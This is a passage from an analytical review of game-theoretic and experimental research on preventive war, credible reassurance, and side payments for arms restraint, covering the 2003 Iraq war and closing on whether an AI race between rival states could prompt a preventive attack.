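Tying hands and reducible costs instead change what an aggressive state will want to do. Even an aggressive state will keep its promise if it would lose at least 50 by breaking it. Both types then send the signal, so the rival still cannot tell which one it faces, but it no longer needs to know because either type will keep the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, such a signal can reveal the leading state's type only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

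The penalty for breaking a promise must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. A larger power shift requires a larger penalty, which fewer people can impose. Foreign governments can punish a state for breaking its word only while it still needs something from them. Voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country seemed to benefit.

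The United States could face a more material penalty if it put valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lost them if it broke its promise. But it could wait until it got the assets back and then attack, or it could use its new power to seize them. Patell and Guest suggest that computing power might partly solve the first problem. The United States could keep a large number of chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely, and the host country could destroy or confiscate them if the United States attacked a rival. They consider this speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

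The leading state could also try to make its own aggression impossible instead of only discouraging it, such as by building AI systems that would refuse to help with it. Its rivals would then have to be sure that the systems they knew about had this limit and that no secret systems lacked it. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a system that refused to design weapons might still help with civilian research that had military uses.

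A separate problem is that a signal can at best show what the present government wants. Another government may be in office when the power shift arrives, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained leading state has a probability p of turning aggressive, its rival will attack when p is greater than c/V, where c is what the rival would lose by fighting and V is what it would lose by being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will attack when the probability is above 10 percent.

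This calculation assumes that aggressive leaders would break the promise. If the penalty for breaking it were large enough to deter them, a change of leaders would matter only if the new ones valued dominance more than the penalty's designers had allowed for. Penalties are therefore better suited than displays of goodwill to a country whose government changes often. Regular diplomacy can help a little, since each new government can renew the last one's assurances, but assurances alone prove little because aggressive leaders could give them too.

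Patell and Guest conclude that under realistic uncertainty, partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. A real rival would not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will be the one to get it. Suppose it puts the chance of each at 50 percent, and the chance that the United States would then use the advantage against it at 30 percent. The overall danger is 7.5 percent, below the threshold of 10 percent. A rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive advantage would be much harder to reassure, though they think a major policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might succeed.

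In their model the rival can only attack or wait, but real states have other options. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) studies a declining state that can contain a rising one by limited measures short of war. Containment reduces a hostile state's incentive to pretend to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. In Yoder's model this evidence is strong enough to avert preventive war even when the power shift is large, and war breaks out only when the two states are known to have incompatible goals. However, containment creates some rivalry between states that could have got along without it. It would probably also have to begin early, because a state that already had a decisive advantage could ignore it.

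## Paying for restraint when arming cannot be seen

A state that is paid not to arm may take the money and build weapons in secret. Its rival knows this and may attack even if it has seen no sign of a weapons programme.

Most research on the problem concerns nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy predicted as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) counted only nine. One possible reason is that some states gave up their programmes in return for concessions.

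### Why a visible deal can last

In Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), two states bargain indefinitely, and one of them can pay to build nuclear weapons that would strengthen it in all later bargaining. Its rival often doesn't have to offer anything, because the potential armer won't start a programme that the rival would credibly attack or that would cost more than it brings in. The rival needs to offer concessions only when the weapons are worth building and it would not fight to stop them. These concessions match the value of the programme, and the potential armer accepts them at once.

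Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The potential armer gets 0.2 while it is unarmed and would get 0.7 once armed. The weapons cost 1 and take one period to build, both sides value each period at 90 percent of the one before, and attacking is not an option. Arming would bring the potential armer an extra 0.5 in every later period, which is worth 4.5 today, or 3.5 after paying for the weapons. A payment of 0.35 per period would match that gain, provided it stops as soon as building starts. The rival would be willing to pay up to 0.45 per period, because it would lose 4.5 if the other state armed. Any payment in between leaves both better off, because they share the 1 saved by not building the weapons.

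The rival has reason to keep paying after the potential armer agrees to hold back. If the payments end, the potential armer will build, and the rival will lose more than it saved. The potential armer keeps this protection because a state that could build a bomb this year can usually still build one next year. The laggard in Stafford and Trager's AI race, by contrast, loses it when it accepts money, because it falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes.

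### When an attack will become credible later

These deals fail if the rival cannot credibly attack today but will be able to later. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, calls this a "window of opportunity" for the potential armer. Suppose that in the illustration the rival will be ready to attack from the next period onwards, and so will have no reason to keep paying from then on. Even if the rival hands over the entire prize today, the potential armer gains only 0.8 by holding back, compared with 3.5 by building at once. A single payment of 3.5 would also fail, because the potential armer could take it and build anyway.

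Spaniel applies this reasoning to the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to start another war, but Soviet leaders worried that it might attack once it had recovered, so they had to build the bomb while they could. The argument explains why a deal would have been hard to reach, although Stalin may not have wanted one on any terms. It also implies that a state's growing ability to attack can prevent a deal that it could have made if it had never been able to attack.

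### Deciding whether to arm in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a potential armer that can hide what it is doing, unlike the one in Spaniel's model. Power shifts in their model only if a state chooses to invest in weapons, whereas in some other models a rising state simply grows stronger.

If the rival can see the investment, there is never a war. Either the shift in power would be too small to be worth fighting over, or the threat of attack is credible and the potential armer doesn't invest. No payment is necessary in either case.

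With secrecy, the basic model runs over two periods:

1. The potential armer, T, decides in secret whether to invest in weapons at a cost of k. The weapons will be ready in the second period.
2. If T has invested, its rival, D, detects this with probability pₛ. If T has not invested, D never gets a false alarm.
3. D either attacks, which ends any weapons programme, or offers T a share of the first period's prize.
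4. In the second period they bargain again, and T gets a larger share if it now has weapons.

Let wT(0) and wT(1) be T's war payoffs without and with weapons, wD(0) be D's war payoff against an unarmed T, and δ be the weight on the second period. The effect of arming is δ[wT(1) − wT(0)], which is what T would gain and D would lose. Debs and Monteiro compare this effect with three thresholds:

- If the effect is no larger than k, T has no reason to arm.
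- If it is no larger than the cost of a preventive war, 1 − wT(0) − wD(0), D would rather live with the weapons than fight. T may arm, but there is no war.
- If the effect multiplied by (1 − pₛ), the chance of escaping detection, is no larger than k, T is too likely to lose its investment and doesn't arm.

War is possible only when the effect exceeds all three.

Suppose that wT(0) is 0.2, wT(1) is 0.7, wD(0) is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and k is 0.1. The effect of arming is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than both the cost of arming (0.1) and the cost of war (0.3), so whether T arms depends on the chance of detection. T does not arm if (1 − pₛ) × 0.45 is at most 0.1, which requires a detection chance of at least about 78 percent.

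Below that level, T arms only some of the time, and D sometimes attacks without evidence that T has armed. If T always armed, D would always attack, and T would waste its money. If T never armed, D would never attack without evidence, so T could arm with a good chance of success.

With a 50 percent chance of detection, T arms with probability 0.8. When D detects nothing, it still believes T is arming with probability two thirds. It therefore expects to lose two thirds of 0.45, or 0.3, by waiting, the same as it would lose from a war. D attacks 56 percent of the time when it detects nothing and always attacks when it detects arming. Overall, preventive war occurs 73 percent of the time, and 15 percent of these wars are against a T that did not arm.

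| Chance of detection | T arms | Preventive war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 78% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 73% | 15% |
| 75% | 89% | 70% | 2% |
| 78% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection hardly reduces the risk of war until it reaches the threshold, where the risk disappears. Below the threshold, it makes arming more common. The better D's detection is, the more reassured D is when it sees nothing, so T can arm more often before D prefers to attack. A government that can improve its intelligence only from poor to fair will mostly reduce the number of mistaken wars, with little effect on the total number of wars.

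On average, T gains nothing from the chance to arm in secret. It expects 0.38 over the two periods, the same as if it could not arm at all. D expects 1.22 instead of 1.52, a loss equal to the full cost of a war.

D would therefore gain by paying T to hold back. Suppose D could promise T 0.45 of the first prize, instead of 0.2, whenever it detected no arming. If T armed, it would have a 50 percent chance of losing the extra 0.25, which is just enough to deter it. D would give up 0.25 to avoid losing 0.3. But by the time D makes its offer, T has already decided not to arm and will accept 0.2. T can foresee that D will offer only 0.2, so the promise is worthless unless the two sides will meet again.

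### Paying for restraint period after period

In the longer version of the model, the same choices come up every period until T arms. Once T has weapons, it keeps them forever. A preventive war only delays T, which can try again after N periods.

D can now offer T more than wT(0) in every period in which D detects no arming. D has a reason to keep paying, because if it stops, the deal ends and the two sides go back to secret arming and frequent wars. However, the payments also make a strike more attractive, because a successful strike keeps T disarmed for N periods without any payments. D will therefore pay no more than the cost of a war spread over those N periods.

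Let M be wT(1) − wT(0), the strength that T would gain by arming, and let C be the cost of war, 1 − wT(0) − wD(0). A lasting deal is possible if

[(1 − pₛ)δM − (1 − δ)k] / [pₛ + (1 − pₛ)δ] ≤ δ(1 − δ)C / (1 − δᴺ⁺¹)

The left side is the smallest payment per period that keeps T from arming, on top of the 0.2 it gets anyway. The right side is the most D is willing to pay.

With the same numbers as before and a 50 percent chance of detection, T needs about 0.23 per period. D will pay at most 0.14, even if a strike would delay T by only one period, so there is no deal. If D detects arming 90 percent of the time and a strike would delay T by ten periods, T needs 0.035 and D will pay up to 0.039, so a deal is just possible.

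Without payments, D would need a detection chance of 98 percent to keep T from arming in this version. The threshold is higher than the 78 percent in the two-period version because T's weapons now last forever. Payments lower it, but by how much depends on what a strike could achieve:

| A strike delays T by | Detection needed with payments | The same, if both sides are extremely patient |
|---|---|---|
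| 1 period | 67% | 70% |
| 10 periods | 89% | 95% |
| Forever | 92% | 100% |

As in Baliga and Sjöström's endless rivalry, patience makes a deal harder. A patient T cares more about the lasting benefits of weapons than about paying for them once, so it asks for more. A patient D cares less about the one-time cost of a war that would save it many payments, so it offers less. As both sides become extremely patient, the condition approaches

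(1 − pₛ)M ≤ C/(N + 1)

which can easily fail. Only better detection, a costlier or less effective strike, or less dangerous weapons would then make a deal possible.

More effective strikes also lead to more mistaken wars. Suppose there is no deal and D has a 50 percent chance of detecting arming. If a strike delays T by one period, T arms about 10 percent of the time and 90 percent of preventive wars are mistaken. If a strike delays T by ten periods, T arms 2 percent of the time and 98 percent of the wars are mistaken. In both cases D attacks about 96 percent of the time. These figures are extreme because the weapons in the example are cheap and permanent, so T would always try to build them unless an attack were almost certain. But the general result doesn't depend on the example, and it suggests why a powerful state might attack a much weaker one on thin evidence.

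### Watching a programme as it advances

A nuclear programme usually takes years, and a rival can learn about it along the way. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that invests in a programme that advances partly by chance, and a rival with imperfect intelligence about the state's efforts and progress. If there is no deal, the rival waits until the bomb seems imminent before attacking.

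Luck then plays a large part in the outcome. The programme may succeed before the observer realises how advanced it is, a worrying estimate may start a crisis, or the observer may attack a programme that was far from producing a bomb. Bas and Coe find that in most historical cases, the programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain how the two states dealt with each other.

They also conclude that better monitoring, or measures that slow a programme down, may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that an observer that trusts its intelligence can wait longer, which makes starting a programme less dangerous. A state that pays for restraint while improving its surveillance should therefore not assume that the two policies reinforce each other.

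### Inspections that reveal too much

If secrecy is the problem, a state that might arm could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this. In their model, the state can either open itself to inspection or stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites.

A closed deal works if the potential armer has enough to lose by cheating. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let S be everything the two sides save by having a deal, and G the potential armer's gain from successful arming, compared with what it would get if caught. When periods are short, a closed deal is possible if roughly

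[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The rival can offer a reward of at most S for restraint, and it withdraws the reward if it catches the potential armer trying to arm or if the new weapons appear. Suppose S is 1, the gain from the weapons (G) is 5, the potential armer spends 0.1 (k) on an attempt, and the chance of success in any period (λ) is 10 percent. To deter arming, the rival must detect a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles, it must detect 88 percent. The rival must therefore watch a state with advanced nuclear technology much more closely than a beginner.

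How easily arming can be detected depends on the weapon too. Spies can count warships, but they would struggle to count cyber weapons, which look much like civilian software. Coe and Vaynman also think it is easier to check that a country with advanced nuclear technology has no more than a hundred bombs than to check that it has none, because one hidden bomb matters less when the country already has a hundred.

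Inspectors can detect arming that spies and satellites miss. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however much the weapons would shift power. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. They may find out how weak the army is, or meet officers willing to join a coup. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side is tempted to attack.

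Sometimes no level of inspection can keep both sides in a deal, even if one side pays the other. This happens when the inspecting side's option to attack with what it has learned and the inspected side's option to shut the inspectors out and start arming are together worth more than everything there is to share in peace. Money from outside might help, and so would a better choice of what to inspect. For example, inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for a nuclear bomb, by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs.

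In Debs and Monteiro's model, wars happen because D cannot see what T is doing. Coe and Vaynman reply that T could let D see, and would if D could credibly promise not to exploit what it learned. On their account, hidden arming is partly the result of another commitment problem.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits this reasonably well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weak, while Britain opposed them because they might reveal weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where the risk to other secrets seemed small. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 percent of the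 world's military spending over two centuries, though Coe and Vaynman do not show that the trade-off was responsible for all of it.

### When the payer says it cannot pay

The payer can also have secrets. It may miss a payment because its parliament refused the money or because it decided to cheat, and the receiver may be unable to tell which. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared 2010) models an aggressive country that demands concessions from a peaceful one in every period and can go to war instead. The peaceful country is sometimes unable to pay, but only it knows when.

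If the aggressive country always accepted this excuse, the other country would never pay, so some missed payments must lead to war. Suppose a payment costs 1, a war in the next period would cost the payer 4, and the payer values the next period at 90 percent of this one. It will pay only if a missed payment brings at least a 28 percent chance of war. At that minimum, a payer that is unable to pay one time in ten will face war almost 3 percent of the time, even if it never cheats.

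Yared finds that the aggressive country does better to respond to early missed payments by demanding more later than by going to war, since a larger payment only moves wealth from one country to the other, while war destroys it. After several missed payments, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can make the payer meet them. If the payer misses the next payment too, the aggressive country goes to war, after which it may forgive the payer and try peace again. This cycle can continue indefinitely if both countries are patient, war is very costly and concessions cost the payer little. Otherwise they end up in permanent war.

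The young United States was in the payer's position when the Barbary States of North Africa demanded tribute for letting American ships cross the Mediterranean safely. The United States missed several payments because its budget was small and Congress resisted. The ruler of Tripoli kept raising his demands, which led to the First Barbary War of 1801 to 1805. The settlement restored peace and forgave some of the American debt, but the United States missed more payments. In 1815 it won a second war, which ended the tribute system.

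Yared's payer is buying off an attacker, not paying a state to stay unarmed, but the same problem could arise in a deal for restraint. A potential armer whose payments stop has to decide whether its rival is short of money or has abandoned the deal. If it starts arming whenever a payment is late, the deal will not last long, but if it never does, its rival has little reason to pay on time. Making payments easy to verify and hard for a legislature to block would help with both problems.

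### Iraq before 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main example of a mistaken preventive war is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had tried to build a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. After that war, the United Nations kept severe economic sanctions on Iraq and sent inspectors to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998 and did not let inspectors back in until 2002. After the invasion, Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

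In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an exchange with David Lake, Debs and Monteiro (2013) use their model to explain the invasion. American leaders believed that a nuclear Iraq would be a major shift in power, and they expected an easy war because they had won easily in 1991. The attacks of September 11, 2001 also made them less confident that they would detect a threat in time. The model predicts that a state may attack under these conditions without proof that its rival is arming.

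The model also explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional weapons could do enormous damage to American allies, so the cost of preventive war was high. Those weapons also meant that the United States could do little to North Korea even before it had a bomb, so the bomb would change less. In the model's terms, the effect of arming was smaller than the cost of preventive war.

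Lake agrees with much of this but raises three objections. He argues that there was no real uncertainty, because everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He also thinks Saddam Hussein did not prove his innocence because he wanted Iran and potential rebels at home to believe he might still have the weapons, and that the model misses this. Finally, the administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion, which Lake does not think a rational government would have done.

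Debs and Monteiro reply that American officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They point to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which treats even a very unlikely catastrophe as certain. In their model, a 1 percent chance of arming justifies a war only if the weapons would do at least a hundred times as much harm as the war. They also note that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so his doing so cannot explain the timing of the war.

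Lake's point about costs seems the hardest to answer. The model takes the expected cost of war as given, so it can explain why a government that expected a low-cost war would fight, but not why its estimate was so wrong. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain the war.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because it feared the United States would use them to organise a coup. Iraq had some reason to worry, since by the late 1990s the United States was openly seeking to remove Saddam. But inspectors could not reassure Washington unless they could look everywhere.

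In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) thinks this explains why Iraq wanted to keep inspectors out but not why it took such a large risk. The United States had responded to Iraq's obstruction in 1998 with only four days of bombing, and Schram suggests that Saddam expected a similar response. If so, America's skill at limited strikes made its threat of war less effective, because Iraq thought bombing was the most likely punishment.

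The captured records of Saddam's meetings offer more direct evidence. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, uses them to argue that the main commitment problem was on the American side. Iraq wanted the sanctions lifted, but Saddam and his advisers came to believe that nothing they did would end them. As early as August 1991, he complained that Iraq had given up its weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

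Their pessimism had some basis. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year, Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam's government.

Pauly finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Iraqi officials seem to have hidden their past programmes because they feared that admitting to them would bring more punishment. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons along with the records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. When Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 and revealed what he knew, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents. The CIA concluded years later that Iraq had genuinely been trying to disclose its past programmes, but at the time Western governments took the handover as proof of how well Iraq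 could deceive them.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Debs and Monteiro explain why the United States might attack without proof, and the others explain why proof never came. Pauly's evidence on Iraqi motives is the strongest because it comes from private conversations, although advisers who feared Saddam may not have spoken freely even in private.

But they suggest different remedies. If poor detection was the main problem, more intrusive inspections might have prevented the war. If Iraq feared what inspectors would pass on to the Americans, it might have accepted inspectors who could not share its other secrets. And if Pauly is right, Iraq had little reason to cooperate with any inspectors unless the United States could credibly promise to lift the sanctions.

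## How people behave when payments are tried in the laboratory

Iraq is hard to interpret partly because outsiders can only guess what each side expected from war. In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix the odds, the costs and the possible deals, and see whether people behave as the models predict. The results are useful for comparing one set of rules with another, but not for estimating how often states would fight, because the participants are usually students playing for small sums.

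### A preventive war for tokens

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports such an experiment with 470 students at Nanjing Audit University. In each of two stages, a rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens with a declining player, who either accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, ends the game and gives the winner all 20 tokens, whatever they agreed earlier. The declining player wins 80 percent of fights in the first stage and 30 percent in the second, the same odds as in the two-period illustration.

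Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. As in the illustration, the declining player can expect nothing more in the second stage after a full offer in the first, so peace is worth at most 10 tokens, 1 less than fighting. A side payment of slightly more than 1 token would close the gap, but the rules did not allow one, so the experiment tests only the problem that a payment is supposed to solve.

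In one variant, the declining player's initial chance of winning is 70 percent instead of 80. War is then worth 9 tokens, which the rising player can match in the first stage. Another variant keeps the baseline odds, but the rising player announces both offers at the start and the computer carries them out. Offers totaling at least 11 tokens should then prevent war. In the baseline, rising players also announced a plan for the second stage, but they could change it. Students played 20 rounds, each with a random partner and role, and those in these three versions earned about $10 on average.

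In theory, the declining player should always attack in the baseline and never attack when the power shift is smaller or offers are binding. In the experiment, declining players attacked in 56.6 percent of baseline rounds, 41.0 percent of rounds with the smaller power shift and 44.3 percent of rounds with binding offers. The differences are in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. The effect of the power shift is clearer in rounds where the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage. In those rounds, declining players attacked 46.8 percent of the time in the baseline and 25.1 percent with the smaller shift.

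Most students seem to have understood the commitment problem. Rising players in the baseline offered all 10 tokens more than half the time, but offered less than half a token on average if the game reached the second stage. Declining players did not measurably respond to the announced plans.

They may have accepted so often in the baseline because a full offer was safe and seemed fair. Fighting gave them an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5, while accepting a full offer gave them 10 for certain. Anyone who dislikes risk might prefer the 10, and it may have seemed fair because it is exactly half of the total.

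The wars under binding offers are more surprising. Some happened because rising players offered too little. They offered less than 11 in total in 42 percent of rounds, and declining players attacked in 60 percent of those rounds. But declining players also attacked 32 percent of the time when the total was 11 or more. Resentment at getting the smaller share can't explain these attacks, because an offer of at least 11 left the rising player with at most 9. Some declining players may have enjoyed the gamble, which paid the same on average as an offer of exactly 11.

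Rising players also gained nothing from making binding offers. They earned 3.6 tokens per round, compared with 3.7 in the baseline, although in theory they should have gained 10. Declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. If this result carried over to states, a rising state would have less reason to make its promises binding than the theory implies.

### Talking, meeting again and the cost of fighting

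Abbink and colleagues changed the baseline in four other ways. In one version, the players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round. In another, the same two people played all 20 rounds in fixed roles. A third version raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9, and a fourth cut it to 1. *Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2023), the published version of the study, reports the same overall pattern.

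| Version of the game | What war is worth to the declining player at first | Prediction | Attacks in the first stage | Attacks after a full first-stage offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% (total offer of 11 or more) |
| Messages | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
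| High cost of fighting | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Low cost of fighting | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Non-binding messages between players reduced attacks by about half. Rising players who could send messages often offered 5 tokens in the first stage, and their partners attacked after 31 percent of these offers, compared with 66 percent in the baseline. Accepting 5 makes little sense unless one expects about 5 more later. Abbink and colleagues find that the formal announcement of a second-stage plan still had no measurable effect, so they doubt that trust in those plans explains the result. But pairs agreed on even splits in their messages, and it is hard to see why declining players would have accepted 5 without some trust in what their partners had written.

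In the high-cost version, war was worth only 7 tokens to the declining player, so an offer of 7 should have been enough. Declining players held out for 10, rising players learned to offer it, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds. A payer who works out only what its rival expects from war could therefore offer too little, because the rival may also have a view about what is fair.

The fairness of an offer no longer made much difference when fighting cost little. Declining players could expect 15 tokens from war, and they attacked about as often after an offer of 10 as after smaller ones.

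### Payments that bind and payments that do not

*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) studies actual side payments. Two players want a prize worth 60. If they fight, each decides how much to spend, neither gets the money back, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In theory, each should spend 15 and expect a profit of 15. Before any fight, one player (the proposer) can offer the other (the responder) a payment not to fight.

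The experiment had three versions, with 104 American students playing 30 rounds against changing partners. One version had no payments, and the players had to fight. In the binding version, a responder who accepted the payment gave up the prize. In the non-binding version, the responder could take the money and fight anyway. The theory predicts that if payments are binding, proposers will offer 15 and responders will accept. If payments are not binding, it predicts that proposers will offer nothing and every pair will fight.

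| | No payments | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Fights avoided | 0% | 67.5% | 14.4% |
| Average spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Joint profit, out of a possible 60 | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Without side payments, the two players together spent almost the entire value of the prize on fighting. Binding payments prevented most of this loss, but responders still rejected 32.5 percent of the offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3, far more than anyone could expect to gain by fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake (in other experiments, students have spent money to win a prize worth nothing) and that some would rather lose money than accept an unequal split.

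Proposers were right to offer more than 15, because responders accepted only 17 percent of binding offers between 0 and 20. At that rate, a proposer who offered 15 would have earned about 11 on average, whereas proposers actually earned 22.7. Their problem resembled screening, except that the responders' hidden trait was stubbornness rather than strength or low costs.

Non-binding payments raised joint profit by 17.3, compared with 41.4 for binding ones. To estimate how much of each gain came from avoiding fights, Kimbrough and Sheremeta multiplied the share of fights that pairs avoided by the typical cost of a fight. Avoided fights accounted for 87 percent of the gain when payments were binding but only 39 percent when they were not. The rest came from players spending less in the fights that still took place.

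In the non-binding version of this study, pairs avoided 78 of 540 fights, where theory predicts that they would avoid none, and they fought less intensely in the others. Abbink and colleagues' summary, that non-binding payments do not help reduce conflict, is therefore too harsh. Responders also stayed out of the fight more often after larger offers: 9 percent of the time after offers of up to 20, 33 percent after offers of 20 to 40, and 46 percent after larger ones. But some of these responders might have stayed out without being paid, and the version without payments cannot be used to check this because its players had no choice about entering the fight.

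Most recipients took the money and fought, which is the more important weakness. Responders accepted 327 offers of more than zero, but pairs avoided only 78 fights, so at least three quarters of those acceptances led to a fight. Non-binding payments had some effect, but probably not enough to justify a large one. By a rough calculation from the rates for offers between 20 and 40, a proposer who offered 30 would lose about 5 on average, while fighting without paying was worth about 6.

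*Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) reports a later experiment by the same researchers on whether it matters how the proposer got that role. All payments were non-binding. In one version, chance decided who would be a proposer. In the other, students took a general-knowledge quiz and the top half earned the role. The instructions described the responder as someone who "may attempt to take" the prize from the proposer.

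Pairs avoided 23 percent of fights when proposers had earned their role and 16 percent when they had been chosen at random. The main reason seems to be that proposers who had earned their role kept trying to pay for peace. In the last ten rounds they still offered 16 on average, while randomly chosen proposers' offers had fallen to 7. Yet the two players' joint profit was no higher when the proposer had earned the role. Randomly chosen proposers spent less in a fight if the responder had accepted their payment than if it had been refused. Those who had earned their role spent just as much in both cases, which Kimbrough and Sheremeta interpret as spite towards people who had taken their money and attacked. A state that believes it owns what it is paying to protect might react in the same way.

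### When a longer future makes war more likely

Patience should make preventive war more attractive, as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) by varying the known probability that the computer would end a game after each period. Two students divided a prize in every period. The proposer's chance of winning a fight rose from 30 percent in the first period to 70 percent afterwards. A fight cost each side a fifth of one period's prize, and the winner took the whole prize in every period that followed.

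The declining player should reject any first-period offer when the chance of another period is 70 percent, but should accept an offer of 73 percent of the prize when the chance is 30 percent. Tingley assigned 36 students to each condition. After some experience with the game, declining players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the future was likely to be long and 51 percent when it was likely to be short. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference among offers of at least half the prize was larger and statistically significant (61 versus 45 percent). Many of the wars in the short-future condition probably happened because proposers offered too little, an average of 63 percent of the prize.

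This result can be consistent with the finding that students who kept the same partner fought less, because war had different consequences in the two games. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, the loser of a war returned at full strength in the next round and could retaliate, whereas in Tingley's game a war ended the bargaining for good. A decisive preventive war between states would be closer to Tingley's game. States also rarely get 20 chances to practise the same power shift with the same rival, so the benefit of repeated play in Nanjing is probably a poor guide to what diplomacy can achieve in a single crisis.

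Economic prospects may also matter. In a rivalry game that Jiang helped to design, players challenged each other most often when economic prospects were declining and least often when they were growing. Under growth, the established power was less likely to challenge in the early periods, which moderated the rising power's behaviour later.

Growth can also speed up a power shift. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment with 360 participants to study this, but have posted no results with the registration. Closer economic ties increase the total to be divided, the cost of war and the size of the power shift. In most versions, the declining player can also impose sanctions by paying 2 points to improve its later odds. Dong and Huang (2026) predict in *Pre-Analysis Plan* that moderate integration leads to war and deep integration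 to peace. War is worth 15 points to the declining player at both levels, but the first stage offers only 13 at the moderate level and 20 at the deep level. At the deep level, the threat of sanctions should also raise the declining player's peaceful share from 15 points to 18.

### Hidden strength remains untested

Players in the games run by Abbink and colleagues and by Tingley knew the odds and costs of war. Players in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's contests did not know how much their opponent would spend, but they knew that both sides valued the prize equally and that each unit of spending counted the same for both. These experiments test commitment and provide no direct evidence about bargaining with a rival that conceals its strength.

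No published experiment appears to combine a coming power shift, a side payment and hidden strength. Nobody has therefore tested in this setting whether people offer too little when they are unsure of a rival's strength, or whether a generous offer alarms receivers because they take it as a sign that a large power shift is coming.

A small change to the Nanjing game would test the first of these. Suppose the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent, and only that player knows which. War is then worth 9 or 13 tokens to that player. Suppose also that the rising player can add up to 5 tokens of its own to the first-stage offer. If it offers 9, the weaker type accepts and the stronger one attacks, which leaves the rising player with 4 tokens on average. If it offers 13, both types should accept and it keeps 7. A rising player who cares only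 about money should therefore make the larger offer. But many students in Nanjing offered too little even when they knew what their rival could expect from war, so some would probably risk the smaller offer.

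## Judging proposals to share AI between rival states

Unlike the students in Nanjing, who knew the odds and the cost of every fight before they chose, governments considering whether to share AI with a rival know neither. They also can't be sure that there is an attack to prevent. If there isn't, sharing AI to prevent one may strengthen the rival without any benefit.

### Could AI lead to a preventive attack?

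Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a version of this research from RAND, an American research institute. It lists four things that determine the risk:

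- what kind of power shift leaders expect
- how well the available methods of attack would work
- how much those methods would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, including extreme demands once the rival is stronger

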